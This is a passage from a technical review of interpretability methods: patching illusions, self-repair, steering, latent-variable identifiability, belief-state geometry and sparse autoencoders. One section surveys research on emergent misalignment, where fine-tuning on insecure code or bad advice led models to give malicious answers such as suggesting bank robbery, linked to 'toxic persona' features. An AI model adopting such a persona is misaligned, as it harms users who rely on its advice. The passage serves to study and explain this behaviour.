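The difference can affect which features a researcher chooses. In an example Guo and colleagues chose as an illustration, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a 34.9% probability of being the next word after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature that a statistical measure ranked first hardly changed this probability, but ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40.3%. The gradient had closely predicted both results.

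Gradients are reliable only for small changes. Guo and colleagues found that the gradient predicted the effect of slight steering almost exactly, but when they steered by five times a feature's highest observed activation, the prediction was off by more than half for most features. A gradient can also be near zero for a feature that matters a lot. If the output behaves like a switch, a small change to the feature has no effect, but a large one changes the answer.

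### A successful patch through a dormant route

Running the intervention avoids the problem of predicting its effect, but a successful intervention can still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a network that takes a number x and has three internal units:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x
output = 2h₂ + h₃

The output is always x, and h₃ alone produces it. No later part of the network uses h₁. The unit h₂ is dormant, meaning that changing it would affect the output, but it is 0 on every input.

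Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and replaces part of its activation with the corresponding part from x = −1. The table shows the effect of doing this along each of four directions.

| Direction of the patch | Patched activation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0), the unread unit | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 1, 0), the dormant unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1), the working unit | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
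| (1, 1, 0), the unread and dormant units together | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last patch works perfectly, although h₃ still has its old value. To patch along a direction, the researcher measures how far each activation extends along it and adds the difference. Along (1, 1, 0), the activation for x = 1 extends 1/√2 and the one for x = −1 extends −1/√2. The patch therefore adds

(−2/√2) × (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (−1, −1, 0)

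The difference comes entirely from h₁, which the network ignores, but the patch writes half of it into h₂, which the network reads. This gives h₂ a value it never has in normal operation. A researcher who looked only at the output might conclude that the network stores x along (1, 1, 0).

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They looked for where the model represents which name came first in the task about Anna and Tom that Mahale later used. Their method, distributed alignment search, trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in the desired way. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured by the difference between the two names' scores. A 100% reduction means the average preference disappears.

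| Patch in layer 8 | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0% |
| Trained direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching one trained direction in the MLP had a large effect, but patching the whole MLP did not. The MLP has 3,072 units but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its dimensions have no later effect. These dimensions can still vary with the order of the names. The patch along the trained direction apparently took the order from them and wrote it into a dormant direction. In the residual stream, by contrast, removing the part of the direction that has no later effect made little difference, and Makelov and colleagues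 conclude that the model uses the direction found there.

Dormant routes are probably common in MLPs that lie between two components which communicate with each other. They may also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that does not seem to store it. For example, a simple change to one such layer can make a model name a different city for the Eiffel Tower. The edit may create a new route to the answer instead of altering the old one.

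### The reply from Wu and colleagues

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed distributed alignment search, object to the word "illusion" and argue that such results are discoveries about how information is distributed in a network.

They first apply the test for dormant routes to h₃, the only unit that carries the input to the output in the small network. The output ignores every direction perpendicular to (0, 2, 1). Removing the ignored part of (0, 0, 1) leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). By their calculation, patching along this vector has only 20% of the original effect, changing the output from 1 to 0.6 instead of −1. The test would therefore wrongly classify h₃ as an illusion.

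The 20% figure depends on using the shortened vector without rescaling it. Patching along a direction normally involves rescaling the vector to length 1, which gives the patch its full effect. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but calculating the patched output directly shows that the loss disappears. However, the dormant route then passes the test too, because removing the ignored part of (1, 1, 0) leaves a vector along the same line, (0, 2, 1). In a network with a single output, any patch along that line copies the output from one run to the other. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot tell the two routes apart in this network, though for a different reason. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

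Their second argument is that the small network has more than one correct description. Let a = h₁ + h₂ and b = h₁ − h₂. Both equal x on every natural input, and the output is

a − b + h₃ = x − x + x

In this description, a carries x to the output and b cancels it. The patch along (1, 1, 0) changes a without changing b, so it reveals a real pathway whose effect b normally cancels. Makelov and colleagues accept that the labels in their example depend on the choice of axes, but they find it implausible that MLPs throughout real models would contain pathways that cancel so exactly.

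In both descriptions, h₁ and h₂ together contribute nothing to the output in normal operation. A researcher can check this without choosing axes by replacing both units at once. The activation becomes (−1, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Patching the whole MLP in GPT-2 is the same kind of check, and it did not push the model towards the other name. This result is better evidence against the MLP direction than the test Wu and colleagues criticise.

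They also doubt that the MLP direction shows anything, because patching it flipped only 4% of the answers. They point out that a large percentage reduction in preference can be trivial. If a patch lowers the probability of one name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the preference halves but the answer stays the same. That is a fair criticism of the measure, but GPT-2's initial preference was much stronger, averaging about 33 to 1. A reduction of 46.7% would lower that to roughly 6 to 1, which is a considerable effect for a single direction in one MLP, even if it rarely changes the answer.

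Wu and colleagues have a stronger case about the experiment on facts, which trained and tested a direction on the same pair of facts. With so many dimensions available, finding some direction that works is unsurprising. They recommend training on many examples and testing on new ones. This would rule out directions that fit a single case, but a dormant route could also work on new examples, just as the direction (1, 1, 0) works for every value of x.

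Much of the disagreement is about which claim the patch is meant to support. Patching the MLP direction changes GPT-2's preference, but the evidence does not support the claim that GPT-2 normally uses this direction to keep track of the names.

### Self-repair

Interventions can also make a component look less important than it is. Suppose that an attention head adds 3 to the score of the correct answer. When a researcher ablates it, a later head responds by adding 2 more than usual, and the score falls by only 1. The head's direct effect is 3 and its total effect is 1:

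total effect = direct effect − compensation

Both numbers are valid, but they measure different things. The total effect measures how much the network depends on the head after any compensation by later layers. To measure the direct effect, a researcher has to hold the later heads at their values from the original run.

This kind of compensation, called self-repair, happens in real language models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), cited by Hu and colleagues, found that later components partly make up for ablated attention heads, to a degree that varies across inputs. A head with a small average effect may therefore matter a great deal on some inputs. Makelov and colleagues mention the same problem as a source of false negatives in patching.

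Animal brains can also recover from damage. In *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, researchers permanently silenced many of the inhibitory neurons in a brain region that zebra finches need for singing. The birds' song was severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days and then returned almost to its original form, although some of the activity in the region remained abnormal.

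Monkeys' eye movements give a clearer example of redundancy. *Methods matter*, a review of such techniques, describes two brain structures that can each trigger rapid eye movements, the frontal eye field and the superior colliculus. Destroying either structure impairs these movements only temporarily, but destroying both causes lasting impairment. An experimenter who destroyed one structure at a time and examined only the long-term effects could easily conclude that neither was needed.

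A brain can take weeks to recover from damage and may reorganise itself in the process. A language model's weights do not change when a researcher ablates an attention head, so any compensation has to come from later layers responding to the altered activations in the same run. This compensation is closer to the immediate effect of silencing a brain region than to the slow recovery afterwards.

### Necessity and sufficiency

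Researchers often describe an ablation as a test of necessity and a patch as a test of sufficiency. A component is necessary if the behaviour fails without it, and sufficient if activating or replacing it is enough to produce the behaviour. In the network with two copies of X, each copy is sufficient but neither is necessary. If an output instead requires two units to be active at once, each unit is necessary but not sufficient.

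Attention heads 6 and 10 in layer 8 of GPT-2 are important for identifying which name came first, but they depend on other heads in the layer. Wu and colleagues trained a direction on the combined output of the layer's heads, leaving out one head at a time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10 caused the largest drops in how often patching gave the predicted answer. But patching a direction in head 6 alone never gave that answer, and patching one across both heads did so less than 20% of the time.

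Whether a component is necessary or sufficient depends on the rest of the network. An attention head may be unnecessary only because another head can take over, or sufficient only because the rest of the sentence already provides the other information needed for the answer. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) reviewed 138 studies in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* and concluded that researchers should state which interventions and contexts a claim of necessity or sufficiency covers.

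### Activations outside the natural range

The patched activation (0, −1, 1) cannot occur naturally in the small network, since h₂ is always 0. Many interventions produce impossible states like this. Setting a unit to zero may give it a value it never normally has, and steering can push an activation far beyond its usual size. Even a patch built from natural values may combine them in a way no input would. Replacing a whole layer at every position avoids this, because the network had the new state on another input, but it also replaces everything else the layer contains.

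Unnatural activations can show what a component would do under unusual conditions, which matters if someone might attack the model or plans to steer it. But they are weak evidence about what the component normally does, because later layers may respond to them in ways that training never shaped.

Interventions with sparse autoencoders have an additional source of error. An SAE rebuilds an activation h imperfectly, so replacing h with a modified reconstruction changes it in two ways at once. If the feature activations change from z to z′, Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend using

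h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

where the columns of D are the feature directions. The edit then leaves the reconstruction error as it was, and has no effect at all when z′ = z. It may still lead to an unnatural state. To check for this, researchers can use feature values that occur on real inputs, compare the edit with random changes of the same size, and vary its strength to see whether the effect appears only at extreme values.

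### What steering shows

When steering works, adding a direction to the network's activations is enough to change the output in the contexts tested. The network may still not normally use that direction for the same purpose, since the added vector might act through a pathway that is usually inactive or affect several properties at once.

Steering results also depend on how well the model performs before steering. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment that strengthened sentiment features in Gemma-2-2B to help it classify film reviews. The model's F1 score rose from 45.3 to 82.5 with one prompt, but only from 86.4 to 89.4 with another. The features may have been equally involved in both cases, but the second prompt left much less room for improvement.

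A failure to steer is also hard to interpret. Joshi and colleagues note that a probe may be highly accurate even though steering along its direction does not reliably change the model's behaviour. The network may not use the property, or the probe's weights may point in the wrong direction for steering, as when a probe subtracts a noisy unit to read a signal more clearly. In a benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer in 32 languages. Steering with directions from a linear probe scored 48.6 out of 100 for answering relevantly in the right language, compared with 84.5 for steering with differences between average activations and 67.7 for asking for the language in an English prompt.

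The other directions worked well, so the probe's lower score cannot mean that the model doesn't use information about language. If the researchers had tried only the probe, they might have underestimated how much control these activations gave them. A negative result would be more convincing if researchers tried several kinds of direction, at different layers and strengths, and showed that the same procedure succeeds for a property the model is known to use.

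## Latent variables as explanations of activations

To intervene on an activation, a researcher first has to decide which part of it to change. The candidates often come from a latent-variable explanation, which accounts for many observed numbers by a few unobserved ones:

h = Dz + error

Here h is an activation, z contains the unobserved quantities, and the matrix D determines how much each of them contributes to each unit. Suppose three units always have roughly the values 2z, z and −z. The single variable z then explains why the first two rise together while the third falls. In classical models of this kind, the errors are unrelated, so once z is known, one unit's value gives no further information about another's. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) fit the same kind of equation, with few entries of z active at a time.

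A network's latent variables are "unobserved" in an unusual sense. Researchers can record every number the network computes, but they can't observe which combinations of those numbers, if any, it uses in its computation.

### Realist and instrumental readings

Psychologists have long argued about the status of variables like intelligence, which they infer from answers to test questions. Realists hold that intelligence exists independently of the statistical model and causes the answers, while instrumentalists treat it as a convenient summary of them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) argues that psychologists who worry about whether they have estimated someone's intelligence correctly need the realist view, because a summary has no true value for the estimate to match. It also warns that a variable that accounts for differences between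 people may not correspond to any process inside a single person.

The realist claim about a network is that its earlier layers compute z and its later layers use it. The instrumental claim is only that z summarises h well enough for some purpose, such as monitoring. The twelve-unit network for tense and aspect never computes or uses the sum of its four past units, but a monitor for the past tense could still rely on that sum.

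A good fit to the data directly supports the instrumental claim. It is harder to say whether a good fit also supports the realist claim, because variables that do not exist can fit the data very well.

### Thomson's model

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that children's results in different subjects were positively correlated, in a pattern that a single general factor would produce. If test i depends on the factor with strength λᵢ, and everything else about the tests is unrelated, the correlation between tests i and j is

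rᵢⱼ = λᵢλⱼ

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern can arise with no general factor at all. In his model, the mind contains a large number N of small, independent causes. Each test draws on a random selection of them, and the score is their sum. If each cause has variance 1 and test i draws on a share pᵢ of them, the variance of its score is Npᵢ. Two tests share about Npᵢpⱼ causes, so their correlation is

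rᵢⱼ = Npᵢpⱼ / √(Npᵢ × Npⱼ) = √(pᵢpⱼ)

This is Spearman's formula with λᵢ = √pᵢ. For example, four tests that draw on 64%, 36%, 25% and 16% of the causes have the same correlations as four tests that depend on a general factor with strengths 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Under both models, the correlation is 0.48 between the first two tests and 0.20 between the last two, so testing more children would not help to decide between the models.

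The same could happen in a network whose units each respond to many small features. The main direction in which its activations vary would look like one general variable. Steering along it would change many behaviours together, but this would not rule out Thomson's model, because moving along that direction changes all the small features at once. A more informative test would be to change one behaviour, for instance by further training, and see which others change with it. If all of them depend on one variable, and training works by changing that variable, they should all shift. In Thomson's model, the change should spread mainly to behaviours that share many causes with the first.

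### The argument for sparse factors

Many researchers nevertheless expect sparse dictionaries to find variables that networks really use. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Networks encode properties as directions in activation space and add them together. This is the linear representation hypothesis.
2. Only a few of the properties are present in any one input.
3. There are more properties than dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. This is called superposition.
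4. Therefore, a large set of directions that rebuilds the activations with only a few active at a time consists of the network's own variables.

Superposition is possible because high-dimensional spaces have room for many directions that are almost perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016. Three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart, show why sparsity matters. Each feature's reading is how far the activation extends along its direction, and each active feature has strength 1. If only the first feature is active, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero gives the correct strengths. If the first two are active, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each appears at half its strength. If all three are active, they cancel out and every reading is zero.

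In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always active, the network kept the two most important and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon. So training can produce superposition when features are sparse. The number of features in a large language model is harder to establish, because it depends on what counts as a feature.

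### Circles and curves

Days of the week show the difficulty. Engels and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that several language models arrange the seven days in order around a circle. If Monday is day 0, day k is at roughly

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in a suitable plane. Engels and colleagues also intervened on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found evidence that the models use them to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

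Moving forward two days means rotating two sevenths of the way around the circle. Adding a fixed vector does not have the same effect, because the vector that leads from Monday to Wednesday would take Thursday off the circle. A dictionary could assign a separate direction to each day and reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one entry active at a time. But it would list seven features where the model arguably has one variable, the position on the circle, and the list would not show that Tuesday comes after Monday.

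Other variables lie on curved surfaces, or manifolds. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds that when language models represent an inferred mean and spread, the activations for different values form smooth curved surfaces. Steering in a straight line can move activations off the surface and change both quantities when only one was meant to change. Interventions that follow the surface cause fewer of these side effects.

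These examples are consistent with a weaker form of the first premise, since linear methods can still find the plane that contains the days of the week. But the plane's two coordinates are not sparse, because most days have nonzero values on both. The argument for sparse factors works better for properties that are either present or absent than for quantities that always have some value.

### The rotation problem

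Even if activations are exact sums of directions, the data may not determine which directions. Suppose that the entries of z are independent and each follows a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. For any rotation R,

h = Dz = (DR⁻¹)(Rz)

so the directions DR⁻¹ and the variables Rz produce exactly the same activations as D and z. The new variables are also independent and normally distributed, because the joint distribution of z has the same shape from every angle. An entry of Rz might be an equal mixture of tense and sentiment, and no amount of data would give a reason to prefer the original variables.

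This freedom disappears if the variables are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, provided that the mixing is linear and D is invertible. The data then determine the variables except for their order, sign and scale, a result behind the method called independent component analysis. To see why, let z₁ and z₂ be the results of two coin tosses, each 1 or −1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

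| z₁ | z₂ | (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | (z₁ − z₂)/√2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | −1.41 | 0 |

The new variables are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because exactly one of them is zero each time. A method that looks for independent variables would therefore reject them.

A method that looks for sparse variables would choose the alternative variables over the original coins, because half of their entries are zero and their absolute values add up to 1.41 each time, compared with 2 for the coins. This resolves the ambiguity, but with the wrong answer. The method finds the right variables only if they really are sparse, which is why the second premise of the argument matters so much. When there are more variables than dimensions, D also has no inverse, so even someone who knew D would need an assumption such as sparsity to calculate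 z from h.

### Nonlinear mixing

If the mixing can be nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the latent variables. Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999) showed that there are then infinitely many ways to turn the same data into independent variables. One construction, which works for any continuous independent variables, rescales each variable nonlinearly to give it a standard normal distribution, rotates the results, and then undoes the rescaling. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each is a blend of several old ones. A nonlinear mixing function can reverse these steps before mixing, so the new variables can produce identical data.

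Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a similar impossibility result for methods that try to separate the underlying factors in unlabelled data. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and other settings often mattered more than the choice of method. For activations, this means that the data do not determine the features unless we assume linear encoding or put another assumption in its place.

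Latent factors can also be identified from data in which they change separately. Joshi and colleagues describe a method that learns from pairs of texts differing in a few unknown respects. Under its assumptions, the method provably recovers the factors that vary, up to their order and scale. If sentiment and topic always change together in the pairs, the method can't separate them.

How much ambiguity is acceptable depends on the purpose. Joshi and colleagues suggest that a two-class classifier needs the activations only up to an invertible linear map and a shift, because these keep any flat boundary between the classes flat. For steering, it may be enough to know the subspace that a group of related concepts shares. Editing one piece of knowledge requires the individual variables. They also caution that identifiability concerns what someone can recover from the evidence, not which entities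 exist. A theorem could guarantee that everyone who fits a certain model finds the same z, even if the network never computes with it.

### Networks with the same outputs

A different kind of theorem compares two trained networks. A language model usually turns its final activation f(x) into a probability for each possible next token y using a vector g(y):

p(y | x) ∝ exp(g(y) · f(x))

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2021), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, considered two models of this form that give identical probabilities for every input. Choose a reference token y₀. In either model,

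log p(y | x) − log p(y₀ | x) = (g(y) − g(y₀)) · f(x)

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Writing this equation for as many suitable tokens as f has dimensions gives Lf(x) = L′f′(x), where the rows of L and L′ are the differences between token vectors. If both matrices are invertible,

f(x) = L⁻¹L′f′(x)

The final activations of the two models are therefore the same up to a linear map. A linear probe can predict any given property equally well from either model's activations, so linear decodability at this layer depends on what the models predict and not on incidental details of training.

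The theorem does not determine individual features, because a linear map can mix them. A linear map can also change the angles between directions. For example, the map that sends (a, b) to (a + b, b) takes the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. The argument also uses only the final activation, so the models could have computed it in quite different ways.

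Real models never have exactly equal outputs. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen et al., 2025) proves that two models can have almost the same output distributions by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, and still have dissimilar representations. The paper also reports such cases in image classifiers. Rare outputs help explain this. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and another gives it one in a billion, the difference adds less than 0.00001 to the divergence but changes the logarithm of the probability by 6.9, and the equation above depends on logarithms. The paper also defines a stricter distance between output distributions for which closeness does guarantee similar representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had closer output distributions by this measure.

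Researchers can also look for quantities that stay the same when the coordinates change. If a layer multiplies activations by a matrix A, rotating the activations by R replaces A with RAR⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues. *Intrinsic Structure* (Dhor and Chen, 2026) extends this idea to the nonlinear layers of transformers by approximating them with a linear map on a larger set of functions of the activation. Dhor and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, the error in eigenvalues estimated from M samples shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. They observed this rate in one of the three language models they tested. But the corresponding components were worse than ordinary principal components at predicting the effects of ablations, and Dhor and Chen conclude that what can be identified is not the same as what people can interpret.

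### Belief states

Researchers name most latent variables after finding them. Belief states are an exception, because researchers used theory to work out their geometry before anyone looked for it in a transformer.

The theory concerns data from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits tokens as it goes. One simple process repeats the pattern 0, 1, random bit. An observer who arrives at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. After seeing a 1, the observer should believe that the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. A second 1 settles the matter, since it can only have been the random bit, and the next token must be 0. A belief state is this set of probabilities. In general, if η is the current belief, written as a row of probabilities, and T⁽ˣ⁾ contains the probabilities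 of emitting token x while moving between each pair of states, the new belief is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾1)

where 1 is a column of ones, so that the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next token of processes with hidden states. With three hidden states, every belief about the current state is a point in a triangle. For a process called Mess3, the points that an ideal observer can reach form a fractal. A linear regression from the 64-dimensional residual stream to the beliefs reproduced the fractal closely, even on inputs left out of the regression. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the researchers shuffled which belief belonged to which input, the regression's predictions collapsed to a point.

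For Mess3, the next-token probabilities determine the belief, so the fractal might only reflect the network's predictions. A second process, which emits two random bits followed by a third that is 1 if they differ, makes it possible to distinguish beliefs from predictions because many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next token. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). No single layer contained this geometry, so the regression had to combine all the layers to find it. Shai and colleagues also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that solves the same task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

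This is better evidence for a real variable than a feature that researchers found first and named afterwards, since the prediction could easily have been wrong. But infinitely many hidden Markov models can produce the same data. The theory's beliefs are about the states of the smallest one, which may not be the model that generated the tokens. Shai and colleagues did not test whether the networks update or use the beliefs as the theory describes.

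*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) found less evidence that training was responsible for the probes' success. In small transformers trained on processes with four hidden states, linear probes predicted the correct beliefs with R² between 0.78 and 0.93. Probes on untrained transformers did about as well. A probe given only the last four tokens did about as well on one of the three processes and considerably better on the other two. Beliefs may be easier to predict without training in these processes than in Mess3, where the fit improved during training. The earlier study's control, which shuffled the beliefs, does not test whether a short history is enough to predict them.

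Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, intervened on the original Mess3 network. Along the plane found by ordinary regression, which predicts beliefs almost perfectly, steering had practically no effect. The reason is that regression gives a direction of variation in the activations the weight

w = c / (σ² + λ/n)

where c is its covariance with the belief, σ² its variance, n the number of examples and λ a penalty on large weights. Ordinary regression has no penalty. A direction with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001 then gets a weight of 10, while one with variance 2 and covariance 1 gets 0.5. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become about 0.01 and 0.48. In the Mess3 network, a single direction with almost no variance had 91.5% of the ordinary probe's squared weight.

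A probe with a penalty predicted beliefs less accurately than the ordinary probe, but steering along its plane changed the output mostly as the theory predicts. The steering error was 0.002, compared with 0.214 for the ordinary probe. Emneby and colleagues fitted each probe only to predict beliefs, though they chose the size of the penalty by how well steering worked. The result shows that the network has a plane with the right effect on its output, and that this need not be the plane originally used to display the fractal. The plane may simply contain the next-token prediction, because the intervention took place just before the output, in a process where beliefs and next-token predictions determine each other. The result therefore does not show that the network computes with beliefs. Repeating the experiment on the process with 36 belief states would be a harder test.

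### Separate variables or one joint variable

The twelve-unit network raised the question of whether tense and aspect are two variables or one variable with twelve values. For belief states, a similar question can be answered by measurement. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) combined five independent processes, each with a three-dimensional state, into a single stream with 432 possible tokens. Nothing in the tokens indicated that there were five processes. A network that tracked every combination of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, while one that tracked each process separately would need 5 × 2 = 10. To capture 95% of the variation, the first was predicted to need 135 dimensions and the second 10, and the trained transformer used 11.

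The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. This makes beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, so tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still began with about ten dimensions and used more only later in training. This suggests that networks are biased towards representing the processes as separate variables, at least in small transformers. As in Mess3, beliefs corresponded one to one with predictions, so the experiment tested how the networks arrange this information, not whether they represent beliefs or predictions.

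Shai and colleagues also argue that their results contradict an assumption behind sparse autoencoders, that concepts would all be perpendicular given enough dimensions. Within each process's subspace, similar beliefs have similar activations, and a typical belief uses every coordinate. But the subspaces for different processes were nearly perpendicular, so the assumption fits the results better if a feature is a whole subspace than if it is a single direction.

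Nobody knows the correct hidden states for natural language, which makes the theory much harder to test there. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of SAE features that form triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In 5 of 13 candidate groups, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, on at least one of two sets of samples. None of the three controls, built from randomly grouped features, passed this test. Steering was less conclusive because the candidates' scores (0.12 to 0.42) overlapped with the controls' (0.15 to 0.36). The most promising group seemed to track whether a text was in the first, second or third person, but a model used as a judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

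### Personas and emergent misalignment

To explain emergent misalignment, researchers have proposed a latent variable of more practical importance. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training it on bad advice about health, law or car maintenance (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

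To find out what had changed, the team at OpenAI used an SAE with 2.1 million features. They measured how much each feature's average activation rose after the harmful training and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original model with each of these and selected the ten that caused the most misalignment without making more than 10% of answers incoherent. Steering the misaligned models against these features reduced their misalignment.

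The most powerful feature, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, was usually active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on role-play jailbreaks. Several of the other features were related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from its original training data. Strengthening a malicious character makes the bad answers in the new training data more likely, so training strengthens that character, including its other habits.

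Some of the evidence does not depend on steering. The toxic persona feature's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, before the tests detected any misalignment. Reasoning models trained to give bad advice sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They traced these features to web documents from an open training corpus and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

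On Thomson's model, harmful training may instead strengthen many separate tendencies, such as sarcasm, recklessness and contempt, that often occur together in text. The "persona" would then be a summary of them. Wang and colleagues report that the features have different effects. The toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any of the trained models. In *BLOCK-EM* (2026), restraining more features during training generally reduced emergent misalignment further, and it helped to restrain both features that would otherwise have risen and features that would have fallen. This is easier to explain with many causes than with one, although a single variable spread over many SAE features could produce the same result.

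Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed criticism in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They extracted a misalignment direction from each trained model by comparing its average activations on misaligned and aligned answers. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from training on bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (average cosine 0.77), but those from bad medical advice and insecure code were nearly perpendicular (cosine −0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also reports nearly perpendicular directions for different datasets, in a related kind of misalignment.

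These results count against a single misalignment direction that every kind of harmful training strengthens. They are less of a problem for Wang and colleagues' account, which involves several personas. Comparing averages also picks up any other difference between the two sets of answers, including content and style, as *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) acknowledges about its own direction. Insecure-code models may simply write differently from medical-advice models.

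Li and colleagues also found that the trained model's answer to a prompt tended to be less malicious the further the prompt's activation in the original model was from the average activation of the training prompts. The rank correlation averaged −0.73 across twelve combinations of model and dataset, although grouping the prompts into bins first probably made the relationship look tighter. Thomson's model would predict this pattern if nearby prompts share more causes.

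They argue that a general evil persona would not fade with distance, and they compared the trained models with untrained ones prompted to be evil. In the prompted models, the correlation averaged only −0.08 across four models, but it varied widely. It was 0.69 in Gemma and −0.66 in Olmo, where harmful training produced almost the same correlation (−0.65). A trained model might also adopt a persona mainly in contexts that resemble its training. Misalignment would then fade with distance even if the persona were a real variable.

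Superposition could produce a similar pattern without any persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a proposal by Minegishi and colleagues that training that strengthens one feature also strengthens others whose directions are close to it. If two directions have a cosine of 0.3, moving activations one unit along the first also moves them 0.3 units along the second. Features that often occurred together in the original training data tend to have close directions, so training on bad medical advice might directly strengthen a feature for malice. Under this proposal, the size of the effect should depend on the angle between the two features' directions, whether or not the text that activates them involves a character.

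Some of the behaviour to be explained may depend on incidental features of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately. Much of this effect depended on the length of the responses, and once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment.

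## Uniqueness and meaning of learned features

Wang and colleagues found their persona features by searching the dictionary of one sparse autoencoder (SAE). Another SAE trained on the same activations might have divided them differently, in which case "toxic persona" might belong to only one of several possible descriptions of the model. Lin and Liu list four assumptions that researchers make when they attribute behaviour to single SAE features: the SAE finds the network's own directions rather than a rearrangement of them, each feature has no simpler parts, each stands for one concept, and no important feature is missing. Experiments have since challenged all four assumptions.

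### What the training objective rewards

An SAE computes its feature activations z with an encoder and rebuilds the activation h from them with a decoder:

z = σ(Wh + c)
ĥ = Dz + b

The function σ sets most entries of z to zero. Training adjusts W, c, D and b to minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λΩ(z)

The first term is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second penalises activating too many features too strongly, and λ sets its weight. In the original design, Ω(z) is the sum of the entries of z, known as an L1 penalty. This penalty also makes features look weaker than they are. If a single feature is active with strength 1, the SAE minimises (1 − z)² + λz, which gives z = 1 − λ/2. Doubling the length of every column of D and halving z would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, so designers usually fix the columns' length at 1.

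Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the k largest entries of z for each activation and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some activations can use more features than others. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature and sets the feature to zero when its value is below that threshold. Researchers usually measure reconstruction by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than using the average activation every time.
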